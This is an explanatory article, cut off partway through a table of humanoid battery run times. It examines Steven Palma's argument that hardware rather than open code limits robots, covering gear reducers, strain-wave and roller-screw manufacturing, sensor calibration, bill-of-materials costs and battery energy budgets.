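# Physical chokepoints in robotics: how actuators, batteries, precision parts and manufacturing limit what open software enables

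## What is the argument that hardware, not code, limits robots?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do, and moves. The computing part is increasingly free, because companies and volunteers publish control code, recordings of robots at work and trained neural networks that anyone may download, use and change. Building the machine itself from motors, gears, sensors and batteries still takes tools, money and practice. Some people argue that if hardware is what holds people back, then open robot software adds little danger, and governments worried about dangerous robots should watch the hardware instead.

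In *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (10 June 2026), Steven Palma argues that hardware, not code, limits robots. Palma works at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets. AI Week's conference speaker page, *Steven Palma Morera*, lists Palma as technical lead of LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics project, so Palma has a stake in the answer.

Palma points out that software arrives in seconds, but actuators (the units that move a robot's joints), batteries, precision hardware, factories and industrial expertise don't. Palma puts hardware lead times in months. On this view, publishing code doesn't give anyone a fleet of robots, and restricting it leaves the real constraints in place. Palma generalises from biosecurity, where screening orders for synthetic DNA supposedly works better than restricting publications: "When a technology has real-world chokepoints,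 that's where safety policy belongs."

Palma lists broad categories of chokepoints but doesn't name a robot part that governments should control, a seller who should check customers, or a kind of customer to turn away. Palma accepts that export controls, weapons treaties and rules for dual-use research (work with both harmless and harmful uses) apply to robots, and objects to secrecy as a default, not to regulation as such. In much of the essay, Palma defends openness on other grounds, mainly that outsiders can audit open systems and that closed ones concentrate power. Those might be good reasons to publish code even if the hardware argument failed.

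### The parts of a robot

*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts robot hardware into five systems: structure, actuation, power, computing and sensing. Structure is the frame, and actuation is everything that produces movement. An actuator usually contains an electric motor, a gearbox or screw, a sensor that measures the joint's position, and electronics that supply current to the motor. The gearbox converts the fast, weak rotation of a small motor into the slow, forceful rotation that an elbow or knee needs.

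The mix varies a lot between machines. VerWey gives these typical figures:

| | Humanoid | Industrial arm | Wheeled mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 20–30 or more | 6–7 precision motors | 2–4 drive motors |
| Power | 2–4 kWh battery | Fixed supply | 1–3 kWh battery |
| Main sensors | Depth cameras; force, balance and touch sensors | Joint position sensors, sometimes a camera | Laser rangefinder, cameras, proximity sensors |
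| Cost | $50,000–500,000 | $20,000–150,000 | $15,000–80,000 |

A shortage of "robot hardware" could mean several things, because different robots need different parts. A humanoid needs roughly ten times as many actuators as a wheeled robot, and a factory arm needs no battery. Robots also have no standard bill of materials (the list of a product's parts and their costs), which VerWey says keeps component makers from reaching economies of scale. The industry definition VerWey uses excludes drones, but they also have motors, batteries, sensors and computers, and the argument about downloads applies equally to them.

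### The layers of software

The lowest layer of a robot's software consists of small programs on microcontrollers that regulate each motor many times a second. The next layer, middleware, lets one program read every joint and send commands to motors of different makes. A program called the policy runs above the middleware and turns camera images and joint positions into movements. It is now often a neural network. The top layer may be a language model that breaks an instruction like "clear the table" into steps.

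Many policies learn by imitation. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes how a person steers the robot, for instance by moving a second "leader" arm that the robot copies, while a computer records video and the movements. A network then learns to reproduce the movements, and the robot runs the network on its own.

These networks differ greatly in size, which affects how fast they run on a given computer. Cadene, Alibert and colleagues (2026) timed several of them in *LeRobot*. ACT, with 52 million parameters, takes about 5 milliseconds per prediction on a high-end gaming graphics card. It can learn one task from as few as 50 demonstrations, but users must retrain it whenever the conditions change. The larger π0, with 3.5 billion parameters, handles many tasks but needs about 209 milliseconds per prediction on the same card, and on a 2021 laptop it never finished within the five-second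 cutoff.

A robot that needs a new command 50 times a second can't wait 209 milliseconds for each one, so the network usually predicts a chunk of future actions at once. The robot works through that chunk while the network computes the next one, and the software merges the two where they overlap. The network can also run on a separate computer and send its chunks over a connection, so the expensive processor need not be on the robot. Running open software well still takes hardware, but some of that hardware is a graphics card that many gamers own.

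### What LeRobot and the open models supply

LeRobot covers most of these layers. Cadene and colleagues list its parts as middleware for motor control, a common dataset format, ready-made learning algorithms and the system for running them. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in that format. The project also supports robots with published parts lists, from a single SO-101 arm at about €225 to the two-armed ALOHA at about €21,000. More than half of the contributed datasets come from the SO-101 and its near-identical predecessor, which suggests that cheap robots have done much to spread the software.

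In July, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) added robot models from NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. One of them has a version that can control an SO-101 without further training. Users without a graphics card can rent one through the same training command.

LeRobot's developers also publish hardware designs. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) presents a two-legged robot made from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts that cost about $2,500. It has no upper body yet, its early demonstrations include standing, and the announcement discourages anyone who wants an advanced humanoid. The project's stated motivation is that humanoid hardware is often expensive, closed or fragile, so many people can train a policy in simulation but few can try it on a real machine. That supports Palma's view that hardware is the harder half, though the project aims to make it easier. Palma's Hugging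 Face profile page, *Steven Palma*, lists the announcement, published about three weeks before the essay, among Palma's articles.

The strongest open models in late 2026 include "world-action models", which learn from large amounts of video to predict both what will happen next and how the robot should move. The video company Runway released one, Praxis-1, on 11 November. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), it has 27 billion parameters, is licensed for commercial use and can run on a computer mounted on the robot. Runway compares it with three other open models on RoboLab-120, which NVIDIA's *RoboLab* describes as 120 simulated manipulation tasks such as stacking and tool use. Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), about a quarter of the size, scored 42.9%, NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano 36.8%, and π0.5, a successor of π0, 28.0%.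 Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi, also publish open models, as TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reported in August.

The best robot control overall, however, is not open. NVIDIA's own RoboLab-120 ranking has four entries above Praxis-1, led by a language-model agent called AMP1 at 86.0%, though NVIDIA doesn't mark which entries are open. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into a broader index. Two closed general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, lead that index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. They control a robot by writing code for it, which is slow and expensive for now. On one benchmark with real robots, the best language model completes only a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each success takes roughly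 half an hour and costs about $115 in model use. Playground projects that this share will reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, but that extrapolates from only three months.

Software also affects what a robot can do with the same hardware. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model controlled the same simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, on ten tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial. None could reliably load a dishwasher (five dishes reached the rack in 90 trials), and none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, a gap that comes from the software because the robot was identical.

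Data and practice matter as well. In *榜单之外* ("Beyond the Leaderboards", 2026), the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 followed 15 teams that had 48 hours to make an open model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, work on real two-armed robots. Some contestants had never touched a physical robot, and they struggled despite having the code and the hardware. The organisers' 647 demonstrations left out some of the objects, such as star fruit, so the teams had to record their own. One team added over a hundred but failed to beat its first-round score because the new recordings matched the test tasks poorly.

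"Hardware, not code" is therefore too strong if it means that code no longer limits robots. The policy argument needs only the weaker claim that hardware would still stop the wrong people even if good code were free.

### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and control points

Palma moves from "bottlenecks" to "chokepoints" within a few sentences as if they were the same, but they differ, and a regulator also needs a control point. A bottleneck is the input that currently limits how much a producer can make. A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers and substitutes that whoever controls it can deny it to others. A control point is a step at which a government can enforce a rule against the people it wants to stop without overburdening everyone else.

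A planetary roller screw uses threaded rollers to turn a motor's rotation into strong straight-line motion. VerWey cites financial analysts who judged it one of the few humanoid parts that nobody can yet mass-produce, along with certain torque and touch sensors. VerWey calls this view optimistic because it implies that the rest of the supply chain is ready. The screw is therefore a bottleneck for a company that wants to build humanoids in volume, but whether it is a chokepoint depends on how many firms can make it and what could replace it. A ban on the screw would slow humanoid production, but it seems a poor way to control dangerous robots in general, because a wheeled robot runs on a few drive motors and doesn't need one.

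A hardware bottleneck also limits everyone, hospitals as much as attackers. It is a safeguard only if it limits people who would do harm more than it limits others, or if someone can use it to distinguish between them.

### The argument in four premises

Palma doesn't set the argument out in steps, and "regulate supply rather than code" doesn't follow directly from "nobody can download an actuator". Scarcity is a reason to regulate hardware only if the rules can reach the people who matter. Even if hardware rules work well, that doesn't justify leaving code alone, since a government could regulate both. The full argument seems to need these four premises, and evidence could undermine any of them.

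1. *Code alone does not give anyone capable robots.* Taken literally this is close to a truism. The version that matters is that a person who has the code still has most of the hard work ahead. Evidence against it would be people with ordinary skills and equipment regularly getting from a download to a capable machine. So would a market in finished robots good enough for harmful use, because then the buyer lacks only the program. LeRobot already supports the Unitree G1, which its maker sells fully built.

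2. *The physical inputs stay scarce for those who would do harm.* Falling prices would count against this, and so would cheap substitutes for precision parts. Designs like the $2,500 biped are a direct test, and the more they improve, the weaker the premise gets. It also matters how many robots a given harm requires and how good they have to be. A shortage that keeps a start-up from shipping 100,000 humanoids may not trouble someone who wants five crude machines, or a government with its own factories.

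3. *Governments can control those inputs effectively.* This would be in doubt if the important parts came from many suppliers in many countries, or if they were the same motors and batteries that go into bicycles and power tools, so that a seller had no way to spot a worrying order. Past restrictions are the best evidence available. If the targets of those restrictions rerouted their purchases or redesigned their machines, while ordinary manufacturers paid the cost, the premise is in trouble.

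4. *Restricting code adds little protection and costs much.* The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. A clear counterexample would be someone who had the hardware all along and gained a harmful ability from a published model. A lasting gap between closed and open models would also count, since it would mean that withholding a model does keep its abilities out of reach. On the cost side, Palma argues that secrecy mostly hurts researchers, regulators and auditors, while bad actors carry on regardless. That would lose much of its force if a narrow rule, say on one dangerous capability, left nearly all of their work alone.

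## Why are a robot's joints hard to make?

The gearbox in a robot's joint has to convert a motor's fast rotation into a limb's slow, forceful movement. Human joints usually turn at less than 100 revolutions per minute, while electric motors easily exceed 15,000, according to *Beyond Motors* (López García, 2025). When a person jumps, each ankle produces over 400 newton-metres of torque, or turning force, which is enough to hold up 40 kg at the end of a metre-long bar. López García estimates that electric motors still weigh about ten times as much as human joints of comparable torque.

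Weight matters more in a limb than in most machines because each joint carries the ones beyond it. A heavier wrist needs a stronger elbow, which needs a stronger shoulder and, in a mobile robot, a bigger battery. Joints also have to be precise, because a small angular error at the shoulder becomes a large position error at the hand. And they have to give way when pushed, because feet strike the ground and hands bump into tables and people. If the impact can't turn the joint backwards, the gear teeth take the whole shock.

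The demands also change from one movement to the next. Sunbeam (2025) notes in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* that in level walking the ankle does most of its work at 8–12 radians per second (roughly 75–115 rpm). A knee climbing stairs turns at under 2 radians per second but must sustain its torque without overheating the motor. A joint with a high advertised peak torque may still do both of these things poorly.

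### What a gear ratio buys and costs

Engineers call a joint's gearbox a reducer. If its gear ratio is N, the motor turns N times for every turn of the joint, and:

output torque = N × efficiency × motor torque

Efficiency here is the share of the motor's power that gets through the gears without turning into heat. The reducer also changes how hard the motor is to move from outside. Every spinning object has a rotational inertia, which measures how strongly it resists speeding up or slowing down. Someone who pushes on the joint has to spin the motor's rotor as well, and feels this:

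reflected inertia = N² × rotor inertia

The gear ratio, N, counts twice because the rotor has to spin N times as fast as the joint, and the gears then multiply the rotor's resistance by N again at the joint. *Compact Gearboxes for Modern Robotics* (2020), a review that López García co-wrote, explains both effects.

Take a motor that produces 1 N·m and has a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg·m². Ignoring losses, two different reducers turn it into very different joints:

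| | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Output torque | 10 N·m | 100 N·m |
| Reflected inertia | 0.01 kg·m² | 1 kg·m² |
| Joint speed with the motor at 3,000 rpm | 300 rpm | 30 rpm |
| Highest acceleration with no load | 1,000 rad/s² | 100 rad/s² |

Raising the gear ratio N from 10 to 100 gives ten times the torque and a hundred times the inertia. At N = 100, the inertia is 1 kg·m², the same as a 4 kg weight would add if fixed half a metre from the joint. At N = 10, the same weight would be only 5 cm from the joint. The joint has this inertia even if the arm weighs nothing, and anyone the arm hits has to stop it as well as the arm.

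The DexWrist, a robot wrist from 2025, has a 13:1 reducer, which is near the low end of gear ratios. The reducer raises the motor's torque from about 0.25 N·m to more than the 3 N·m the wrist needs. *DexWrist* (2025) calculates that the reflected inertia is still only about 5% of the inertia of a 5 kg load held 7 cm from the joint.

Friction makes the problem worse because gears are less efficient when driven from the output side. *The dynamic effect of mechanical losses of actuators* (2020) calculates that backward efficiency reaches zero once forward efficiency falls to about 50%. At that point, a push on the limb no longer turns the motor, so the gear teeth have to absorb the force.

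A low ratio avoids most of this but requires far more torque from the motor. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. To hold up the same load, the motor in the example needs ten times as much current at N = 10 as at N = 100, and it gives off about a hundred times as much heat. The designer can use a larger motor with more copper and magnet, but that makes the joint heavier again. No single ratio suits everything a robot does. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) points out that different movements of one robot need different mixes of torque, speed and efficiency.

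### Four ways to gear a joint

A strain-wave drive achieves a high gear ratio with three parts. A stiff ring with teeth on its inside surrounds a thin steel cup, the flexspline, which has teeth on its outside. An oval plug inside the cup, the wave generator, presses the cup's teeth into the ring's at two opposite points. The cup has two fewer teeth than the ring. When the motor turns the plug once, the contact points travel all the way round and the cup shifts by two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, that is a hundredth of a turn, so the ratio is 100:1. Harmonic Drive's *Strain Wave Gearing* lists ratios from 30:1 to 320:1 per stage, whereas planetary gears, in which small gears circle a central one, usually reach at most 10:1.

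A strain-wave drive has almost no backlash, the free play that appears when ordinary gears reverse, because many of its teeth press together at once. *Compact Gearboxes for Modern Robotics* puts its lost motion, a broader measure of slack, below 1 arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), compared with 4–6 for conventional planetary gears. At the end of a half-metre arm, 1 arcminute is about 0.15 mm and 5 arcminutes about 0.7 mm. The review also found that strain-wave drives gave the most torque for their weight. But friction lowers their average efficiency below 40–50% when load and speed vary a lot, as they do in a robot that works with people. The drive loses so much torque to friction that, according to *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025), designers often have to add a torque sensor at the output, which adds cost and complexity.

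Most factory arms use a sturdier gear, the cycloidal gear, in which an off-centre shaft makes a lobed disc wobble around the inside of a ring. The disc turns slightly with each wobble, and only that slow turn drives the output shaft. Power Transmission Engineering's *On the potential of high ratio planetary gearboxes for next generation robotics* says cycloidal gears are used in over 75% of industrial robot joints, mainly near the base, and strain-wave drives in about 20%, mainly towards the tool. Cycloidal gears are stiff and survive large shocks, but they are heavy, and their torque ripples as they turn. Manufacturers told the reviewers in 2020 that more compact versions would need extreme precision and cost too much. Even so, a biped in *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) has 25:1 cycloidal gears at the hips and 7:1 planetary gears,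 plus belts and linkages, further down the leg.

Quasi-direct drive instead uses a large motor with a low gear ratio. The two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026) has ratios of 10:1 or less, while *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* gives a typical range of 5:1 to 15:1. Fewer gears mean less friction and backlash, so the joint yields by itself when knocked and software can estimate its torque from the motor current, as *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) explains. The approach also works on larger robots. The *AthenaZero* robot uses it for shoulder joints that need about 90 N·m, with actuators 95 mm across and the drive electronics moved into the torso to keep the arms light.

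Quasi-direct drive lets builders who can accept some extra weight and heat replace the strain-wave drive, a rare part, with more common ones. The gears in the *DexWrist* actuator, for example, are 1045 steel, an ordinary medium-carbon grade. Quasi-direct drive does need a larger motor with more magnet material, which has its own supply problems.

A planetary roller screw converts a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, so a designer can lay the actuator along the shin or forearm and have it move a lever at the joint. A threaded spindle runs through a threaded nut, with threaded rollers between them. The rollers touch the threads over a larger area than the balls in an ordinary ball screw, so the screw carries more load in the same space. If it advances 4 mm per turn, the 1 N·m motor from the example pushes with about 1,570 newtons, ignoring losses. On a 5 cm lever, that force produces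 roughly 79 N·m at the joint, with the same torque and reflected inertia as a 79:1 reducer.

### Making a strain-wave drive

The flexspline is the difficult part to make because its teeth have to stay accurate while it bends twice for every turn of the motor, or 240,000 times an hour at 2,000 rpm. EMAG's *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers* describes how a factory makes one. EMAG sells machines for this work, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but the tolerances it gives are specific enough to be useful.

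A lathe first cuts a rough cup from a strong nickel-chromium-molybdenum steel. The factory then hardens the cup, reheats it to make it less brittle, chills it in liquid nitrogen and reheats it again. The steel ends up at 38–42 on the Rockwell C hardness scale (HRC). Kitchen knives are usually in the high 50s, but a flexspline that hard would crack. After heat treatment a lathe finishes the working surfaces, and a hot oil bath relieves the stresses left in the metal. Honing, a very fine abrasive process, then makes the inside of the cup round.

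The factory then cuts between 100 and 400 teeth by hobbing, in which a spinning cutter and the turning cup stay exactly in step. The cup's wall is less than a millimetre thick, so ordinary clamps would squeeze it out of shape, and even perfectly cut teeth would be wrong once the clamps were released. EMAG instead holds the cup from inside on a mandrel that oil pressure expands evenly, and the mandrel has to run true to within 3–5 micrometres (µm). The finished flexspline may be off-centre by no more than 5 µm, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair. To hold that tolerance, the hobbing machine has a vibration-damping polymer-concrete base, water-cooled motors that don't expand as they work, and software that corrects tiny irregularities in the motors' rotation. Some tooth sizes need custom cutters.

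The wave generator is hard to grind because it is oval. An ordinary cylindrical grinder can't make that shape, so the tool has to move in and out continuously as the part turns. *High-precision complete-machining of Wave Generator for Harmonic Reducer* (Hagenlocher, 2026), on EMAG's blog, gives tolerances of 3–5 µm. Heat from grinding can push a thin part outside that range, as can moving it between machines. EMAG addresses this with a single machine that turns, mills and grinds the part without releasing it.

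Turning, hardening and deburring are routine in any good gear factory. Equipment for hobbing thin cups, grinding precise ovals and measuring the results is rare, but it isn't secret, and a company with enough money can order it. The company then has to find the cutting speeds, clamping pressures and heat-treatment recipe that consistently give good parts, which people learn largely through practice. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026) says that strain-wave production needs dedicated tools, measuring equipment and long qualification periods, so suppliers can't add capacity as fast as electronics makers can.

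Assembly errors can still spoil good parts. Du, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the Axial Assembly Stress and Fatigue Life*, modelled the stress in a flexspline mounted slightly out of place along its axis, and ran fatigue tests to see how such errors affect a drive's life and efficiency.

Manufacturers can't tell from measurements alone how long a drive will last, so someone has to run samples until they break. For *Accelerated Life Test and Performance Degradation Test of Harmonic Drive* (2025), engineers at Shaanxi University of Technology and Xi'an Jiaotong University tested five Chinese-made 75:1 drives this way, each rated for 50 N·m. All five first passed the running-in and noise tests in China's national standards. Three then ran at 100 N·m, double their rated torque, and failed after 6.0, 7.6 and 8.0 hours, although a static-strength formula gave a limit of 334 N·m. The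 fourth ran at double its rated torque for two hours, then at one and a half times, and lasted 8.3 hours in total. The fifth ran for two hours at each of those levels, then at its rated torque, and lasted 167 hours. All five failed because of a fatigue crack in the flexspline.

That result compares poorly with Harmonic Drive's figures. The company says its flexsplines don't fail from fatigue within their published torque limits, so the ball bearing in the wave generator determines how long the drive lasts. It bases its rated torque on 10,000 hours at 2,000 rpm. The Chinese test doesn't refute this, because it used another manufacturer's drives, and the only one run at rated torque had already been overloaded for four hours, which may have started the crack. The test does show that a drive can pass its inspection when new and still break within a working day under overload.

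Durability also matters much more to some users than to others. A factory that expects a robot to work for years needs a drive that lasts thousands of hours, while someone who wants a machine to work once could use a drive that cracks after eight hours.

The German supplier Schaeffler plans to form strain-wave gears instead of machining them, according to The Robot Report, because it thinks machining is slow and expensive enough to become a major bottleneck for humanoids. Forming means pressing or stretching metal into shape, which usually requires costly tooling but then produces parts quickly. If forming works for these gears, it will probably help mass producers a lot but make little difference to small workshops.

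### Making a roller screw

The nut is the hardest part of a roller screw to make, especially in the inverted type, where the machinist has to cut an accurate thread deep inside a long steel nut with a narrow bore. A typical robot nut is about 150 mm long with a bore of about 20 mm, according to EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts*.

The factory makes the nut from a forged or sawn blank, shaping both ends on a lathe while the steel is still fairly soft. A furnace then hardens the nut to about 60 HRC, as hard as a good knife, so that the rollers don't wear it away. Heating warps the part, so the next machine turns and grinds the outside true, and later machines use that surface as their reference. A lathe then bores the hole to size and cuts a rough thread inside it, and a grinder removes the last of the material.

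Cutting the rough thread is the hardest step. On an ordinary lathe, the tool would have to reach seven or more times its diameter into the hole with its far end unsupported, so it would bend and vibrate. EMAG's machine grips the nut around its middle and holds the tool at both ends. A long curl of steel can jam in the hole and ruin the part, so the machine also stands the nut upright to let metal chips fall out, and a high-pressure jet of cutting fluid helps clear them. After grinding, the spacing from one turn of the thread to the next is accurate to within 2 µm. This accuracy matters because a roller screw is strong only because many threads share the load. If a few stick out slightly, they carry more than their share and wear out first.

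EMAG again has a commercial interest, but academic engineers describe the same problem. *Progress and key technologies in thread machining for planetary roller screw mechanism* (2025), a review from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, compares turning, milling, rolling and grinding. It concludes that long internal threads reduce quality and output enough to restrict the use of inverted roller screws. Junker Group also offers grinders that cut internal threads for robot parts, so the machinery doesn't all come from one company.

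Some designers avoid roller screws. The ankle in *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator with Shared Gas-Spring Compensation for Humanoid Ankles* (2026), sized for a 1.7 m, 65 kg humanoid, uses two ball screws instead. A full-sized humanoid leg evidently doesn't always need roller screws, though McKinsey sees few substitutes for them and may well be right about robots that carry heavy loads all day.

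### Bearings, sensors and hands

Bearings are a mature product, but robot joints often need unusual ones. The bearing in a wave generator has to bend into an oval and still roll smoothly. Others have to be very thin to save weight. Schaeffler's *Production reimagined* describes plans to make rings 1 mm thick without machining.

Encoders, which measure the angle of a joint or motor, are also widely available. But to balance a robot on two legs, the controller has to correct a fall before it develops, and McKinsey says that not every encoder or balance sensor on the market is fast, stable and fault-tolerant enough.

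Force sensors are harder to produce in quantity because each one has to be calibrated. A six-axis sensor in a wrist or ankle measures force in three directions and torque about three axes. It is typically a piece of metal fitted with small gauges that measure how the metal deforms. A push in one direction changes the readings of several gauges at once, so no raw signal corresponds to a single force. The manufacturer has to apply a series of known loads and work out a table of 36 numbers (six signals by six outputs) that converts the signals into forces and torques. Each sensor needs its own table because no two deform in quite the same way.

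A factory can therefore sell sensors only as fast as it can calibrate them. McKinsey says the work involves little automation and depends on precise equipment that few companies have. Electric cars have made motors and batteries cheap, but they hardly help here because they don't use these sensors. The limit may not last, though, since removing it wouldn't take much machinery, even if it would take a lot for an industry that builds sensors in small batches. If calibration took an hour and each humanoid had four six-axis sensors, 100,000 humanoids would need 400,000 hours of calibration, or about 46 rigs running non-stop for a year.

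A robot can also do without some of these sensors. With quasi-direct drive, the motor current gives a usable estimate of torque. Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal in *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox*, using a compact planetary reducer that has a high ratio but still turns when someone pushes the limb.

No standard type of fingertip touch sensor has emerged, so it's hard for a large supplier to know which design to mass-produce. Many of the leading designs come from start-ups and research groups.

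Hands combine nearly all of these problems in a very small space. Tesla's Optimus has 28 joint actuators in its body and another 50 in its third-generation hands, according to McKinsey. Fingers and toes likewise account for 68 of the 110 independent movements in Sunbeam's catalogue of the human body. Finger actuators need much less torque than hip actuators, but each one still needs a motor, gearing, wiring and some way to sense its position.

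### What the parts cost and which may run short

McKinsey divides the bill of materials of a typical humanoid like this:

| Part of the robot | Share of parts cost |
|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% |
| Sensing and perception | 10–20% |
| Computing and control | 10–15% |
| Structure | 5–10% |
| Battery | 5–10% |

Hands mostly fall under actuators and sensing in this breakdown. A compatible estimate in RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) puts actuators at over 30% of the cost of a well-equipped humanoid and sometimes over 50% of the cost of a basic one without dexterous hands. The share is lower in well-equipped robots because they also have costly chips, sensors and fingers.

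McKinsey estimates the total cost at $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, and says companies commonly aim for less than $20,000. If actuators make up half the cost and a robot has 30 of them, each costs about $500 in the cheapest of today's robots and $2,500 in the most expensive. In a $20,000 robot, each actuator would have to cost about $330, including its motor, reducer or screw, bearings, encoder and electronics.

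Few companies can buy a finished actuator that suits their robot. McKinsey says that no company supplies humanoid joints the way engine makers supply engines for vehicles, so robot companies mostly design their own. Agility Robotics started with off-the-shelf motors for its robot Digit, but had to modify them heavily and build them into its own leg modules.

McKinsey also ranks parts by the risk that they will become bottlenecks as production grows towards 2035:

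| Risk | Parts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Brushless motors, power electronics, standard bearings, cameras, laser rangefinders, battery cells | Other industries already make them in bulk, and robots need only minor changes |
| Medium | Encoders, balance sensors, some real-time control electronics, vision hardware from self-driving cars | Plenty of capacity, but robots need major changes |
| High: precision motion | Strain-wave drives, planetary roller screws, compact linear guides, rare-earth magnets | Few qualified suppliers, slow expansion or concentrated raw materials |
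| High: force and touch | Six-axis and linear force sensors, touch sensors | Scarce calibration capacity, small suppliers, no common standard |
| High: control systems | Complete computing platforms for humanoids | The chips exist, but nobody sells a standard safety-certified system |

Among precision parts, McKinsey considers roller screws a more acute risk than strain-wave drives. Risk can also differ within a single component, as in a brushless motor, which is low-risk even though its magnets are high-risk. Who controls those magnets is a separate question from how hard the motor is to build.

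The article advises suppliers on where to invest, so its forecast is about volume. It calls the high-risk parts "choke points", but most of its evidence is about bottlenecks in mass production. A group that wants ten robots can buy a few hundred actuators at the current price, or accept heavier joints with ball screws and low-ratio planetary gears.

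## How far do batteries limit robots?

Palma lists batteries and actuators among the things that nobody can download. Batteries could limit how long a robot works before it has to stop, or who can build one at all. Short run times matter to a warehouse that wants a robot to work a full shift. But safety rules on batteries would make sense only if batteries were hard to get, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that they limit run time.

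### Energy, power and weight

Engineers usually give a battery's energy in watt-hours (Wh) and a robot's power, the rate at which it uses energy, in watts (W). A robot that draws 100 W for an hour uses 100 Wh. Battery labels often give volts and amp-hours instead, and multiplying the two gives watt-hours. A 22.2 V, 4 Ah pack, about right for a small home-built humanoid, holds 22.2 × 4 ≈ 89 Wh. If the pack lasts half an hour, the robot draws 89 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 178 W on average.

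A full-sized humanoid needs far more. Suppose it draws 500 W and has to work for eight hours:

energy = 500 W × 8 h = 4,000 Wh, or 4 kWh

mass of cells = 4,000 Wh ÷ 250 Wh/kg = 16 kg

The casing, wiring and protective electronics are extra. The 500 W figure is realistic. Humanoid Hub's *Unitree H1*, a third-party listing, lists an 864 Wh battery and a run time of 1.5 to 2 hours for that robot, which works out to an average of 430–580 W.

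A battery's energy per kilogram depends on its cell chemistry. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Global EV Outlook 2026*, the best current lithium cells with nickel, manganese and cobalt store 265 Wh/kg, compared with 205 for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) and 175 for sodium-ion. The same 4 kWh would therefore weigh about 15, 20 or 23 kg. *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that most humanoids use nickel-based cells because they are lighter, while the cheaper LFP cells go into robots with simpler jobs.

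The robot also has to carry its battery. The usual measure of walking efficiency is the cost of transport, which is power divided by weight and speed. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, put it at 0.2 for people and above 0.7 for today's humanoids. At 0.7, carrying 16 kg of cells at 1 metre per second takes:

extra power = 0.7 × 16 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 1 m/s ≈ 110 W

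Over eight hours of walking, that adds 880 Wh, or another 3.5 kg of cells, which the robot has to carry too. If the original 500 W left out the battery's weight, the battery would end up weighing about 20.5 kg. Doubling it to 41 kg would extend the runtime to about 13 hours, not 16. This is a rough estimate, since the power for computers doesn't grow with weight and a robot that mostly stands at a bench walks much less.

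An unsigned commentary, *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery* (2026), argues that beyond a certain size, a bigger battery shortens the running time. In the calculation above, a bigger battery adds less and less running time but never reduces it. It could reduce it if the extra weight also required heavier motors and a stronger frame. The robot would probably run out of space before the battery got that big. As GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* points out, a human-shaped body has little room for a battery, and the robot has to balance the weight on two legs.

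The problem is harder for drones because they use power just to stay in the air. With the same propellers, the power needed to hover grows as weight^1.5, so a 20% heavier drone needs about 31% more power. Flight time peaks when the battery weighs twice as much as everything else, and adding more battery beyond that shortens the flight. Most small quadcopters fly for less than an hour.

A robot also needs short bursts of power well above its average, for instance to catch itself after a stumble. A current of 1C would empty a full battery in one hour. For the 4 Ah pack, 1C is 4 amps and 10C is 40 amps, which delivers about 890 W. The commentary puts the bursts of agile humanoids at 5C to 15C, which for the H1's battery would mean roughly 4 to 13 kW. Cells that can deliver such currents have thinner layers of energy-storing material, so they hold less energy per kilogram.

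Running the software also uses energy. A 100 W onboard computer would take a fifth of the 500 W budget and need 3.2 kg of cells for an eight-hour day. Running the neural network on a computer off the robot saves most of that, as long as the connection holds.

### How long robots run, and how operators cope

Published run times are hard to compare because makers test under different conditions and don't always give the battery's size. In the table below, the Atlas figures come from Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), those for Digit 5 from Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026), and those for the Walker S2 from Fox News. The Galbot figures come from TechRepublic's *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*, and the Optimus figures from Zhu and Wang. The remaining figures are less reliable because they come from Humanoid Hub's H1 listing, its *1X NEO* listing, and Robotics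 Center's buyers' guide, *The State of Humanoid Robots in 2026*.

| Robot | Battery | Run time per charge | Recharging or swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility Digit 5 (early access in 2027) | Not public | 90 minutes | Charges in 9 minutes |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Not public | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Swaps its own battery in 3 minutes |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Two 48 V packs | 2 hours walking or 4 standing, per pack | Swaps its own battery in about 3 minutes |
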